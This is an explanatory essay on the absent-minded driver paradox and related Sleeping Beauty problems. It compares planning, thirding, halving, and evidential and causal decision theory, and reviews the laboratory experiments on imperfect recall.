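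The passenger in *The Forgetful Passenger* shows the same shift, although he has no control over the car. Before setting out, he gives it a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the road. At an intersection, he has a 2/3 chance of being at the first and a 1/3 chance of being at the second, so the chance of reaching the end is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A ticket that pays $100 at the end of the road is therefore worth $25 to him at the start and $33.33 at an intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry explain that he buys a ticket at every intersection he passes, so he holds more of them on the trips that go further. His plan to buy at each intersection still looks right when he gets there, even though his valuation has changed.

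The driver's two figures can be read in the same way, both correct as fair prices for a claim that pays whatever the trip turns out to be worth. If he buys one claim in the bar, the fair price is 4/3. If he buys one at every intersection, on average he buys 5/3 claims and collects 8/3 per trip, so the fair price is 8/5 each.

He can still go wrong by using the higher figure, 8/5, to judge something that happens only once per trip. Suppose he can take 1.5 at any intersection and end the journey there. Accepting at the first intersection gives him 1.5, while refusing every time gives him an average of 4/3. If he compares the offer with 8/5, however, he will think it is poor and refuse it.

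### A decision program that can be replaced

In their reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein turn the paradox into a test for any proposed theory of rational choice. They imagine a computer program that takes the payoffs of the three destinations and returns the rational probability of continuing. The driver runs it at each intersection. After it gives its answer, he can type Y to have it carry out that answer, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with a fixed probability p* at this intersection and any later one.

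If the program computes the rational policy, one would expect him to type Y whatever p* is. Suppose its answer is 2/3, and that he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Thirding then gives α = 3/5, and installing the replacement is worth 1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*², which is more than 1.6 for every p* between 0 and 2/3. Even a replacement that continues only one time in ten seems worth 1.70, although its ex ante score is 0.37. If he types N for this reason, he will type it at the first intersection on every trip, so his assumption that he may already have passed one and typed Y is false.

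The only answer that always passes the test is p = 4/9, since no replacement looks better to a driver who expects to follow that policy. (The published reply mistakenly says "continue" instead of "exit" with probability 5/9.) But this policy passes because the test allows the same kind of change that whole-policy re-planning assumes: the replacement program governs every later intersection as well as the present one, and the driver's belief about his location stays fixed while he considers it.

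Piccione and Rubinstein remark that it is easy to devise another test that p = 4/9 fails. One way is to make the same offer in the bar. A driver whose program returns 4/9 expects a payoff of 32/27, and he would type N to get a replacement that continues with probability 2/3.

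## Changing one decision while the others stay fixed

A driver who re-plans his whole policy at an intersection chooses a probability of continuing for that intersection and for any later one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that he can do this. They agree that his considerations at an intersection differ from those in the bar, but argue that, when the problem is analysed carefully, the same policy is best in both places, so there is no paradox.

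Piccione and Rubinstein quote the two claims behind this argument. The first is that a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there, not at the other intersection, "where he isn't". The second is that whatever reasoning holds at one intersection also holds at the other, and the driver knows this. So he should treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed, but expect it to match whatever he decides here. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) adopts the same approach for a player who responds to offers without knowing which round it is, on the grounds that an absent-minded player cannot choose all his actions at once because he will forget having departed from his plan.

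Piccione and Rubinstein also describe the idea in their first paper, where they credit discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. They call it the modified multiself approach because it treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self who takes the behaviour of his "twin-self" as given.

### One intersection at a time

Suppose the driver continues with probability b at this intersection and expects to continue with probability c at the other. Under thirding, he is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + c) and at the second with probability c/(1 + c).

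If he is at the first, he goes on with probability b and then faces the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1 − c and 1 with probability c. His trip is worth b(4 − 3c). If he is at the second, he gets 4 with probability 1 − b and 1 with probability b, which comes to 4 − 3b. The average is

[b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b)] / (1 + c) = (4b + 4c − 6bc) / (1 + c)

His belief about where he is depends on c but not on b, because nothing he does now can change how he got here. For a given c, the value is linear in b with slope (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), so he needs to compare only b = 0 and b = 1.

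| c, expected at the other intersection | Value of exiting here | Value of continuing here | Best choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | continue |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 | continue |
| 4/9 | 1.23 | 2.15 | continue |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | anything |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | exit |

By the second of the two claims, b must equal c. If c is below 2/3, the best b is 1, and if c is above 2/3, the best b is 0, so b differs from c in both cases. At c = 2/3, every b is equally good, including 2/3. The policy the driver chose in the bar is therefore the only stable one when he can change only his present action. Exiting with probability 5/9 was stable when he could change the whole policy, but it is not stable here, because a driver who expects to follow it does better by continuing.

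The same restriction removes the conflict in the left-or-right problem, where always choosing left was worth 1 but always choosing right looked better at the repeated information set. An agent who can change only its present move gets 0 by choosing right. If it does so on the first visit, the path begins with right and is worth 0. If it does so on the second, it goes back to choosing left afterwards, and the sequence left, right, left is also worth 0.

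### Why the best plan is always stable

Both examples are instances of a general result, Proposition 3 in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. If a policy has the highest ex ante expected utility, an agent who expects to follow it and uses thirding cannot do better by changing a single action. The proof connects the agent's calculation at the action stage to the slope of U, the policy's score at the planning stage.

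Suppose the agent reaches an information set X with positive probability, and the policy chooses action a there with probability x. If the agent takes action a at X exactly n times on a complete path z, then the probability of the path, P(z), contains x as a factor n times. If we vary x and hold every other probability fixed, P(z) changes at the rate n · P(z)/x.

Each of the n occasions is a separate decision point h on the path, and for each of them

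P(z) = P(reaching h) × x × P(z, given a at h)

Dividing by x removes the middle factor. So each occasion contributes P(reaching h) × P(z, given a at h) to the rate of change. If we multiply by the payoffs and add up over all occasions and paths, we get

∂U/∂x = Σ P(reaching h) · V(h, a)

where the sum covers the decision points h in X, and V(h, a) is the expected payoff of taking action a at h and following the policy at every other decision, including later visits to X. (The division assumes that x is positive, but the formula also holds at x = 0.)

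Under thirding, the agent's probability of being at h is P(reaching h)/N, where N is the average number of visits to X. Its expected payoff from taking action a now is therefore

(1/N) · ∂U/∂x

and N is the same for every action it could take.

Suppose some action a′ has a higher expected payoff at X than an action a that the policy sometimes uses. Then U rises faster with the probability of a′ than with the probability of a, so moving a small enough amount of probability from a to a′ would raise U. A policy that can be improved in this way is not optimal, so every optimal policy is stable.

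We can check this for the driver by writing x for the probability of continuing and y for the probability of exiting, so that U = 4xy + x². The slope of U is 4y + 2x with respect to x and 4x with respect to y. At x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, both slopes equal 8/3. Dividing by the 5/3 intersections he visits on average gives a value of 8/5 for each action, as in the table.

The proof compares slopes, so it identifies improvements that come from small changes in probability. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* presents the stability of optimal plans as a link between planning and action-optimality, Aumann, Hart and Perry's term for stability against a change in the present action. The converse of the result is false, because a slope can also be zero at a policy that is not the best one.

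It also fails if the agent cannot randomise. The driver then wants to exit if he expects to continue, and to continue if he expects to exit, so neither of his two policies is stable. Aumann and his co-authors did not find this case particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest there. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the 1997 paper, counts the lack of a stable choice against the approach, since the planning calculation still has an answer. The post asks why the driver should not remember that answer, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out.

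*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports a similar result for several players. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs. The paper shows that in every such equilibrium, no player expects to gain by changing only one action, or the action at one whole information set, either.

The result depends on how the model describes the agent's information. Board constructs a counterexample by dropping the assumption that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of such a case at the end of their first paper. A driver would recognise the first intersection if he were there, but at the second he cannot tell which one he has reached. With the usual payoffs, his best plan is to continue when he recognises the first intersection and exit when he is unsure, which gets him home every time.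 Suppose that at the second intersection he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting then seems worth 2, the average of 0 and 4. Continuing seems worth 2.5, the average of 1 if he is at the second intersection and 4 if he is at the first and follows the plan from there, so he abandons the plan and continues.

### Why halving breaks the result

A path contributes to the slope of U once for every time the agent takes the action on it. Thirding counts paths the same way, so the two calculations agree. Halving divides a path's probability among its decision points, so paths with more decision points don't get the extra weight that the proof relies on.

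With the plan p = 2/3, a driver who uses halving has a 2/3 chance of being at the first intersection, instead of 3/5. Exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, for an average of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. He would therefore rather continue than randomize as planned. His stable policy is to continue with probability (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74, which has an expected payoff of about 1.316 instead of 1.333. The loss is small, but Piccione and Rubinstein point out that stability fails even in the modified approach if the agent uses halving.

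That calculation applies halving to the driver's location but leaves the chances of his coin unchanged. If he also adjusts the coin's chances, as Schwarz thinks a halfer should, the problem gets worse. Suppose he plans to toss a fair coin at each intersection. Halving gives probability 1/2 to the path that ends at the first exit. It splits the remaining 1/2 equally between being at the first intersection and about to continue, and being at the second. If he then supposes that he is at the first, he gives odds of two to one that the coin he is about to toss will make him exit. More generally, if the coin has probability b of landing on "continue", he gives it only a b/(2 − b) chance of doing so at the first intersection.

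This chance rises slowly while b is small and faster as b approaches 1. The value of b is therefore a curve that bends upwards, and its highest point is always at one end. Whatever the driver expects to do at the other intersection, he does best by either exiting for certain or continuing for certain. But if he expects always to exit, he should continue, and if he expects always to continue, he should exit. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, concludes that no coin is stable for such a driver. His example sets the value of home at 1 and of the other two destinations at 0, so that the best plan is a fair coin, worth 1/4. A driver who expects to toss that coin will think that continuing for certain is worth 3/8. (The post mistakenly gives 1/2.)

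Schwarz's adjusted halving removed the conflict when the driver's present choice also settled what he does at the other intersection, but when the other choice stays fixed, it leaves no stable policy. So neither belief rule supports the original plan by itself, because the result also depends on what we take the driver to control. *Lost memories and useless coins* reaches a similar conclusion about halving and thirding, since combining each with causal or evidential decision theory gives four different solutions.

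### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry think the driver could control his action at a later intersection only by some kind of wizardry, since he can coordinate his two actions only before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that these assumptions are plausible, but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to believe that a change he makes now is a one-off event and no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. In their first paper they describe two extremes, one in which the driver treats his behaviour on future visits as fixed whatever he does now, and one in which he expects to repeat whatever rule he adopts now. They find some appeal in both and do not think either is always right.

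Aumann and his co-authors also complained that nobody had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to asking for a real example of the barber in the barber paradox, who shaves exactly those people who don't shave themselves. They say that if a scenario must come with assumptions that produce consistent behaviour, by definition it cannot contain a paradox.

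Their replaceable decision program seems to be a better answer, because it gives the driver real control over a later intersection. He can type Y to obey a program that continues with probability 2/3, or N to install one that continues with probability 1/3 here and at any later intersection. But if the driver can really do this, typing N is an additional action and should appear in the decision tree. Suppose he types Y with probability y whenever he sees the prompt. Typing N at the first intersection is worth 1. Typing Y takes him to the second with probability 2/3, where Y is worth 2 and N is worth 3. The score of his policy is

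(1 − y) × 1 + y × 2/3 × [2y + 3(1 − y)] = 1 + y − (2/3)y²

which is highest at y = 3/4, where it is 1.375. This is better than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y, because he sometimes installs the replacement only after he has passed the first intersection. At y = 3/4, typing Y and typing N have the same expected payoff whenever he sees the prompt, as Proposition 3 requires. So modelling the driver's extra control explicitly removes the conflict, which supports Aumann and his co-authors. It does so only if he can randomise his typing, though. If he must always type the same letter, Y is the better plan, but at a prompt N still looks better.

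#### Gilboa's two agents

Itzhak Gilboa's version of the problem has two agents, each controlling one intersection. They share the driver's payoffs and take each other's behaviour as given, and there is no planning stage. Gilboa argues that a properly formulated decision problem should never place two decisions from the same path in one information set.

If the agents continue with probabilities b and c, their expected payoff is the average over the two equally likely orders:

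1/2 × b(4 − 3c) + 1/2 × c(4 − 3b) = 2b + 2c − 3bc

The first agent's best reply is to continue if c is below 2/3 and exit if c is above it. The game's only symmetric equilibrium is for both agents to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The first agent's expected payoff, given that it is called on to act, is (4b + 4c − 6bc)/(1 + c), the same expression as for the driver. This agent never acts twice, so it can use ordinary Bayesian updating to reach the belief that the driver needed thirding to reach.

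There is also an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Piccione and Rubinstein regard this equilibrium as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem, since the driver cannot achieve that payoff. Aumann and his co-authors exclude it by requiring the same reasoning at both intersections.

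Piccione and Rubinstein also object that the two-agent description rules out control over a future intersection by definition, so it avoids the paradox rather than explaining it. They doubt that anyone would see the drive as a game between two selves, either of whom might act first. The description does seem natural for the haulage firm with an employee at each exit. If the firm can give the two employees different instructions before assigning them to the exits at random, it can get the payoff of 2.

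#### Revising only on the first visit

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern allowed the driver to revise his whole policy, but only the first time he reaches the information set. A driver who is reconsidering his plan therefore believes he is at the first intersection. The rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, so he keeps p = 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to understand. They suggest that the driver might reason from his wish to change the plan. If he would make any change at the first opportunity, then he can infer from wanting one now that this is the first opportunity. But he should also be able to draw conclusions from not wanting a change. If he reviews the plan and decides to keep it, he might well have done the same at an earlier intersection, so he has no reason to rule out being at the second. Halpern's rule supports the right plan, but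 it requires a belief that would be false at the second intersection if the driver reconsidered there.

Halpern also thought that information sets leave out something important, namely what the driver knows about the strategy he is using. He proposed a richer model that can represent this knowledge. Piccione and Rubinstein describe his paper as the only one in the journal's symposium that tries to extend the standard model in this way.

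#### Doubts about a single answer

Most contributors to the symposium supported p = 2/3. One of them, Pierpaolo Battigalli, allowed the driver some control over future decisions, but less than whole-policy re-planning does. The economist Barton Lipman was less sure. He described the approach in which the driver's new policy applies now and at every later visit, and rejected the idea that there is "one true way" to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. The economist Ken Binmore thought the right approach would remain mysterious until there were satisfactory models of players' reasoning procedures. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Lipman and Binmore both argued that a policy other than the ex ante optimal one could be reasonable.

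They agree with both writers that the standard model does not settle the matter, since it does not specify whether there is a planning stage or how far an agent can change its later behaviour. But they wrote in their first paper that committing oneself to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Their disagreement with Aumann, Hart and Perry is therefore about whether a driver who has not committed himself makes a mistake if he reconsiders more than his present action.

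*Remarks on the absentminded driver* takes a position between the two. It accepts that the driver values his policy differently once he is on the road, even though he always expected to be there, but argues that this gives him no real reason to abandon it. The one-intersection calculation is consistent with this, since the plan's value rises from 4/3 to 8/5 but the driver still has no better option.

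### A driver who is indifferent

A driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection has an expected utility of 8/5 whatever he does at this one. Schwarz argues that this undermines the solution. If the driver knows that he is indifferent here, he should know that he will also be indifferent at the other intersection, so it is hard to see why he should be certain that he will continue with probability 2/3 there. Without that certainty, he may have a reason to exit or continue for certain.

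One answer is that he remembers his plan. Aumann and his co-authors leave coordination to the planning stage, and a driver who settled on 2/3 in the bar can expect to use it wherever he has no reason to do otherwise. His expectation then comes from the plan, so his calculation on the road only confirms a policy he has already chosen.

Another answer relies on the driver's beliefs about what he will do, not on a plan. In a standard example of an unstable decision, you must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. Schwarz explains that the more confident you are of going to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, so your beliefs settle only when you think you are equally likely to go to either. You can then leave the choice to a fair coin. *Absentminded driver*, an entry on LessWrong, suggests that a similar procedure would lead the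 driver to a 2/3 chance of continuing. If he expects to continue less often than that, continuing looks better and he raises his estimate, and if he expects to continue more often, he lowers it. This shows how he might arrive at 2/3, but he still needs to turn that belief into a choice of coin.

The driver's indifference also conceals a large difference between policies. Exiting for certain at this intersection seems to cost him nothing, but if he does so at every intersection, his score falls from 4/3 to 0. In general, if he continues with probability 2/3 + d at both, his score is

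4/3 − 3d²

A change at the first intersection alone raises the score by 2d, and the same change at the second alone lowers it by 2d. These effects cancel out, so he is indifferent. Making both changes together loses 3d², but a driver who treats the other intersection as fixed leaves out this loss.

Schwarz has two further objections to using stability to choose. The first is that stability identifies a best coin but does not rank the others. Suppose the driver has only a fair coin. Tossing it at each intersection has an expected payoff of 1.25, which is better than always continuing or always exiting. But if he expects to toss it at the other intersection, he will want to continue for certain at this one, so stability gives him no recommendation. The planning calculation ranks all three options.

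The second complaint is that the approach gives no solution if there is another motel at the first exit, so that exiting there is also worth 1. This complaint seems to be mistaken. With the extra motel, the score of a policy is 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. On the road, the value of continuing with probability b has slope (3 − 6c)/(1 + c), which is zero at c = 1/2, so the best plan is stable here too, as Proposition 3 guarantees.

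### Drivers in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested what people do in the driver's position. The accounts above predict different behavior, although Aumann and his co-authors were mainly concerned with how the driver ought to reason. If people treat their other decisions as fixed, they should have no reason to depart from the best plan. If they re-plan the whole policy with a fixed belief about where they are, they should exit more often on the road than they planned to.

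*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) describes two earlier experiments. In one, Huck and Müller (2002) matched people in pairs, and each pair represented a single driver, as in Gilboa's game. They compared people who kept the same partner with people who changed partners between rounds. Partners who stayed together could settle into different roles and earn the higher payoff. But nobody had to forget anything, and Huck and Müller did not ask for plans, so their results do not show whether a single person would depart from a plan.

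Deck and Sarangi (2009) made participants lose track of which decisions they had already faced. Participants saw a series of decision trees and had five seconds to choose "exit" or "continue" for each one, while also doing a simple matching task. Every tree appeared twice, and the two choices were applied in order. Participants could not correctly identify later which trees they had seen. In the absent-minded driver problem, they exited more often than is theoretically optimal, as the paradox predicts.

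People might also have planned to exit more often than the theory recommends, so this is not yet evidence of a changed plan. Deck and Sarangi asked for plans in a few cases and found a significant difference, but a participant's planned action applied to both intersections. Levati and colleagues show why this restriction matters, using payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end. Someone who must choose the same action for both intersections should plan to continue, for a payoff of 2. Someone who can randomise separately at each intersection should continue with probability 2/3, for an average of 2⅓. A participant could therefore follow the best available policy at each stage and still appear to have changed their mind.

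Their own experiment let people randomise in the same way at both stages. For each of 56 maps (14 decision trees in four colours), participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". At the planning stage, they chose one urn for each map, and the computer drew from it at both intersections, replacing the ball after the first draw. They first had 15 minutes to practise and could see the chances and average payoff an urn would give.

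At the action stage, the same participants saw every map twice and chose an urn each time. Their first choice applied at the first intersection and their second choice at the second. They made 144 choices without a time limit, including choices for 16 extra maps meant to make the others harder to remember. The experimenters ran four versions of this stage, varying how they produced the absent-mindedness and whether they asked participants to guess which intersection they were at.

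Levati and colleagues found that participants exited more often at the action stage than they had planned to, in all four versions and across ten sets of payoffs. This pattern fits whole-policy re-planning better than the approach of Aumann, Hart and Perry, in which a participant treats the choice at the other intersection as fixed. Such a participant may be indifferent between exiting and continuing at the best plan, so an occasional departure from it would not be surprising. But a participant who expects to exit too often at the other intersection has a reason to continue at this one, so a general shift towards exiting would not be stable.

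Unlike the driver, participants in the experiment made a second choice for each map even if they had already exited, as in Deck and Sarangi's design, though in that case the second choice had no effect. Every path therefore contains two decisions, so thirding and halving give the same beliefs and the results are not evidence for one over the other. With the driver's payoffs, the best plan is still to continue with probability 2/3. A participant who expects to follow it has a 1/2 chance of making the first choice, a 1/3 chance of making a second choice that counts, and a 1/6 chance of making one that does not. If participants re-plan the whole policy with those beliefs fixed, the best probability of continuing falls to 1/3, as it does for the driver. If they recalculate the beliefs for each policy, it stays at 2/3. The shift towards exiting therefore also counts against the suggestion that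 participants recalculated their beliefs in this way.

Participants may also have had a clue about where they were. In the basic version, a map's first appearance always came before its second, so participants could do better by continuing more often early in the session and exiting more often later. As a check, Levati and colleagues included versions that imposed absent-mindedness in another way. The shift towards exiting appeared in those versions too, so the clue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

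## Treating identical decisions as a single choice

In Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis, the driver first evaluates a choice at one intersection, and only then requires that he choose the same way at the other. A driver who follows evidential decision theory uses that requirement in the evaluation. If he decides now to continue with probability p, he should expect to do the same at the other intersection, where he has the same information and reasons in the same way. So he evaluates p as if it applied at both.

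*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of change for any decision tree. The agent replaces its behaviour at every point in its current information set, past and future, and keeps its original policy at all other information sets. We can call this linked choice.

In whole-policy re-planning, the driver kept the belief about his location that was based on his old policy. With linked choice, the new probability also applies to any intersection he has already passed, so his belief must change too.

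### The driver's calculation with halving

Schwarz argues that a driver who reasons in this way faces no paradox if he uses halving. There are three cases to consider.

| Where he is | Probability with halving | Value of the rest of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| First intersection, about to exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| First intersection, about to continue | p/2 | 4 − 3p |
| Second intersection | p/2 | 4 − 3p |

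The last two cases have the same value because the second intersection decides the trip in both of them. The policy is therefore worth

p/2 × (4 − 3p) + p/2 × (4 − 3p) = 4p − 3p²

which is exactly its score in the bar. At p = 2/3, each case has probability 1/3 and the values are 0, 2 and 2, for an average of 4/3.

Because the whole formula matches, the driver on the road ranks every coin as he did in the bar. Schwarz considers this important because the driver may not own the ideal coin, or may have to pay for one. A fair coin is worth 5/4 to him both in the bar and on the road. If he used thirding and treated his choice at the other intersection as fixed, he would value a fair coin at 3/2 or more, whatever he expected to do there.

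The result depends on applying halving to the coin as well as to the driver's location. A driver who halves only his location assigns probability 1 − p/2 to being at the first intersection, and multiplies this by p to get the chance that he is there and about to continue. At p = 2/3, that chance is 4/9 rather than 1/3. He values a policy at (4p − 3p²)(3 − p)/2, which is highest when p is about 0.58, so he still departs from the plan.

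Schwarz adjusts the coin because a driver at an intersection has no information about how the first toss turns out. His overall confidence that it lands "continue" should therefore equal its known chance, p. That confidence is split between being at the first intersection and having already passed it, so each case gets p/2. The drawback, as described earlier, is that he must assign "continue" a probability below its known chance if he supposes he is at the first intersection.

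Schwarz concluded in 2008 that anyone applying standard decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. But in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he later described halving as the most plausible answer if rationality constrains how a person's beliefs develop over time, and said that thirding follows if it does not.

### How thirding counts a decision twice

A driver who combines linked choice with thirding recalculates his belief for each policy, as we saw earlier, and prefers to continue with probability 0.53.

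To get home, the driver has to make two decisions, to continue and then to exit. Under linked choice, he credits his present decision with the effect of both. If he is also a thirder, he gives the trip double weight, because he could be making his present decision at either intersection, and at each he credits it with the full effect. A causal thirder also gives the trip double weight, but credits each decision only with its own effect. An evidential halfer credits his present decision with the effect of both, but counts the trip once.

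We can see the same thing in the ticket that costs Beauty x at each waking and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The policy of always buying scores 1 − 1.5x, so she should plan to pay up to 2/3. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also expects to hold two tickets if the coin landed tails. She values buying at

2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = (4 − 5x)/3

and will pay up to 4/5. At a price of 0.75, buying looks worth about 8 cents per dollar of prize, but the policy loses 12.5 cents on average. A causal halfer makes the opposite mistake. She gives tails a probability of only 1/2 and considers only one ticket, so she stops buying at 1/2.

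### Why linked choice can agree with the plan

The driver's result is a special case of a more general one. The general result applies to any information set X that the agent's policy reaches with positive probability, with the policy held fixed at every other information set. Let R be the probability that the agent reaches X at least once.

The first time the agent arrives at X, it hasn't yet acted there. Its chance of getting that far depends on chance moves and on its choices at other information sets, so R is the same whatever it does at X.

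The halving rule, in its general form, starts from the probabilities of complete paths at the planning stage. It discards the paths that never cross X and divides the probabilities of the others by R, so that they add up to 1. If a is the agent's behaviour at X (which may be random), its expected payoff given that it is at X is

V(a) = (1/R) × Σ P(z | a) · u(z)

where the sum covers the paths z that cross X. The ex ante expected utility covers all paths, so

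U(a) = R · V(a) + K

where K is the contribution of the paths that miss X. The agent never acts at X on those paths, so K doesn't depend on a either. Since R is positive and neither R nor K changes with a, whatever maximises V also maximises U.

For the driver, R is 1 and K is 0, so his two formulas are identical. Suppose instead that half the time the barman takes his keys and puts him in a taxi, an outcome worth 3. He then values his policy at 3/2 + 1/2 × (4p − 3p²) in the bar and at 4p − 3p² when he sees an intersection. Both are highest at p = 2/3. The factor of 1/2 has the same effect here as it did for the traveller on the bus.

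The proof fails for thirding, because the agent multiplies each path's probability by the number of times the path crosses X, and divides by the average number of visits instead of by R. That average can depend on what the agent does at X, and for the driver it is 1 + p. The difference disappears if every path that reaches X crosses it equally often. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings game, Beauty always wakes three times, so the factor of 3 cancels and an evidential thirder chooses the best policy too.

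An agent using linked choice has to consider random behaviour explicitly, because a mixture of actions can be better than every pure action, as it is for the driver. A causal agent only needs to compare pure actions.

When the problem has only one information set, as the driver's does, the policies that are stable under linked choice and halving are exactly the best policies. If there are several sets, the agent can revise its behaviour at only one at a time. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to a team with one player for each information set, where all players share the same payoff. The stable policies are the Nash equilibria of the team's game, so a stable policy may not be the best one if improving it requires two players to change together.

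Given the equation, the belief rule also seems to add nothing to the agent's ranking of its options, since the agent could compare ex ante scores directly. *Imperfect-Recall Games* scores both linked changes and changes to a single decision this way, by their effect on ex ante utility, and argues that the approach suits teams and AI agents. An agent that compares ex ante scores also needs no belief about where it is in an information set that its policy never reaches. R is 0 for such a set, so the formula for V would require dividing by zero.

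### Double halving and Lewis's halving

David Lewis, Elga's first critic, was also a halfer, but his rule differs from the one in the proof. When Beauty wakes without knowing the day, both rules assign probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. They disagree if the researchers then tell her that it is Monday.

On Lewis's view, she rules out Tuesday and rescales the remaining probabilities. Heads had 1/2 and Monday after tails had 1/4, so heads rises to 2/3. Under the other rule, she returns to the probabilities she had before the experiment and rules out any coin outcome in which she is never told that it is Monday. She is told this at some point whether the coin lands heads or tails, so heads stays at 1/2. Philosophers call this double halving because the answer is 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. A thirder also ends at 1/2, but starts from 1/3.

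Schwarz's solution works with either version, since nobody tells the driver where he is. But the general result requires double halving. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, then offer her a single ticket that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She gets this offer once however the coin lands, so the policy of buying has an expected value of 1/2 − 0.40 = 0.10. A double halfer buys the ticket. If Beauty follows Lewis's rule instead, she now gives tails a probability of only 1/3, so she refuses it. Linked choice doesn't change this, because she makes only one decision.

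Double halving has its own drawback, which is that it breaks the usual rule for updating beliefs. Normally, a person who learns that a possibility is false rules it out and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. On waking, a double halfer considers heads twice as likely as the combination of tails and Monday, but once she learns that it is Monday, she considers heads and tails equally likely. She needs a reason to treat information about the day differently from other information. The good decisions that double halving leads to may be a reason, but they aren't obviously a reason to believe anything about the coin.

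### The four pairings

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) examine these combinations in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* ("De se" refers to beliefs and choices about oneself and one's own position.) Tewolde and colleagues, including Oesterheld and Conitzer, restate and reprove the main results. Every policy with the highest ex ante expected utility is stable for an evidential agent who uses double halving. Every policy stable for that agent is also stable for a causal agent who uses thirding.

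The first part follows from the equation above. If no policy scores higher, no linked change can raise V. The second part uses the slopes from the proof about changing a single action. If an agent cannot gain from any linked change, it cannot gain from a very small one. To a first approximation, a small linked change affects the ex ante score in proportion to what a causal thirder expects to gain from changing one decision, so the causal thirder expects no gain either.

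The converse does not hold. In Three Awakenings, suppose Beauty expects to press Right every time and collect $100. A causal thirder keeps pressing Right, because pressing Left once and Right the other two times would pay nothing. An evidential agent switches to Left, because she compares pressing Right every time with pressing Left every time, which pays $200.

The remaining two pairings carry no such guarantee, as the driver and the ticket both show.

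| Pairing | Driver's probability of continuing | Most Beauty will pay for a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential choice, double halving | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Causal choice, thirding | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Evidential choice, thirding | about 0.53 | 4/5 |
| Causal choice, double halving | no stable policy | 1/2 |

(The driver's halving rows adjust the coin's chances.)

The two successful pairings support the same policy for different reasons. The evidential halfer thinks every other coin is worse than the planned one, whereas the causal thirder is indifferent about his present choice. Conitzer proves a related result: in additive games, a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante payoff, but a causal halfer sometimes fails to. He doubts that this settles what Beauty should believe. The table gives his doubt some support, since either belief can lead to good decisions when paired with the right decision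 theory.

The two decision theories, as Tewolde and colleagues define them, coincide in problems without absent-mindedness because the agent has no other decision at the same information set to link with the current one. The belief rules also coincide in these problems.

### Whether one choice settles the others

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this mathematics and still reject linked choice. If the driver is at the second intersection, exiting gets him home. Yet linked choice rates exiting for certain at 0, because if he learned that he exits, he could infer that he is at the first intersection. The causal theorist will say that exiting neither puts him there nor changes what he did earlier, and that the evidential driver confuses what his choice indicates with what it causes.

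One reply, which Schwarz explores in his draft, is that the driver knows for certain he will choose the same coin at both intersections, because he cannot pick his coin at random or make a slip. So when he asks what would happen if he chose a particular coin, he should ignore any possibility in which he chooses different coins at the two intersections. Schwarz compares this to facing a perfectly reliable predictor, though he leaves open whether causal theorists would agree about that case.

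This reply seems fragile because a tiny change in what the driver believes would abruptly change the recommended way of calculating. If the driver allows even a small chance of a slip, the two choices could differ, and a causal theorist can again hold the other choice fixed. Evidential reasoning doesn't have this problem, since a choice that almost always matches the other is still strong evidence of it.

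Schwarz also suggests that causal theorists may be holding the wrong thing fixed. If the driver's expectation is about what he chooses at any intersection, it covers the present one, so he can't treat it as independent of his current choice. Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation avoids this problem by using separate probabilities for the present intersection and the other one. Schwarz's argument against this separation ultimately relies on the driver's certainty that his choices at the two intersections will match.

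Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a family of views on which an agent chooses the result of its reasoning, not only one physical act. If the driver reasons the same way at both intersections, the result determines both acts, and his choice is in that sense prior to each of them. *Absentminded driver* notes that his imperfect memory is enough to correlate the two acts, without anyone predicting what he will do. A causal theorist can reply that a fact about the result of some reasoning isn't an event the driver can bring about. Cooper and colleagues call this kind of influence "(pseudo-)causal".

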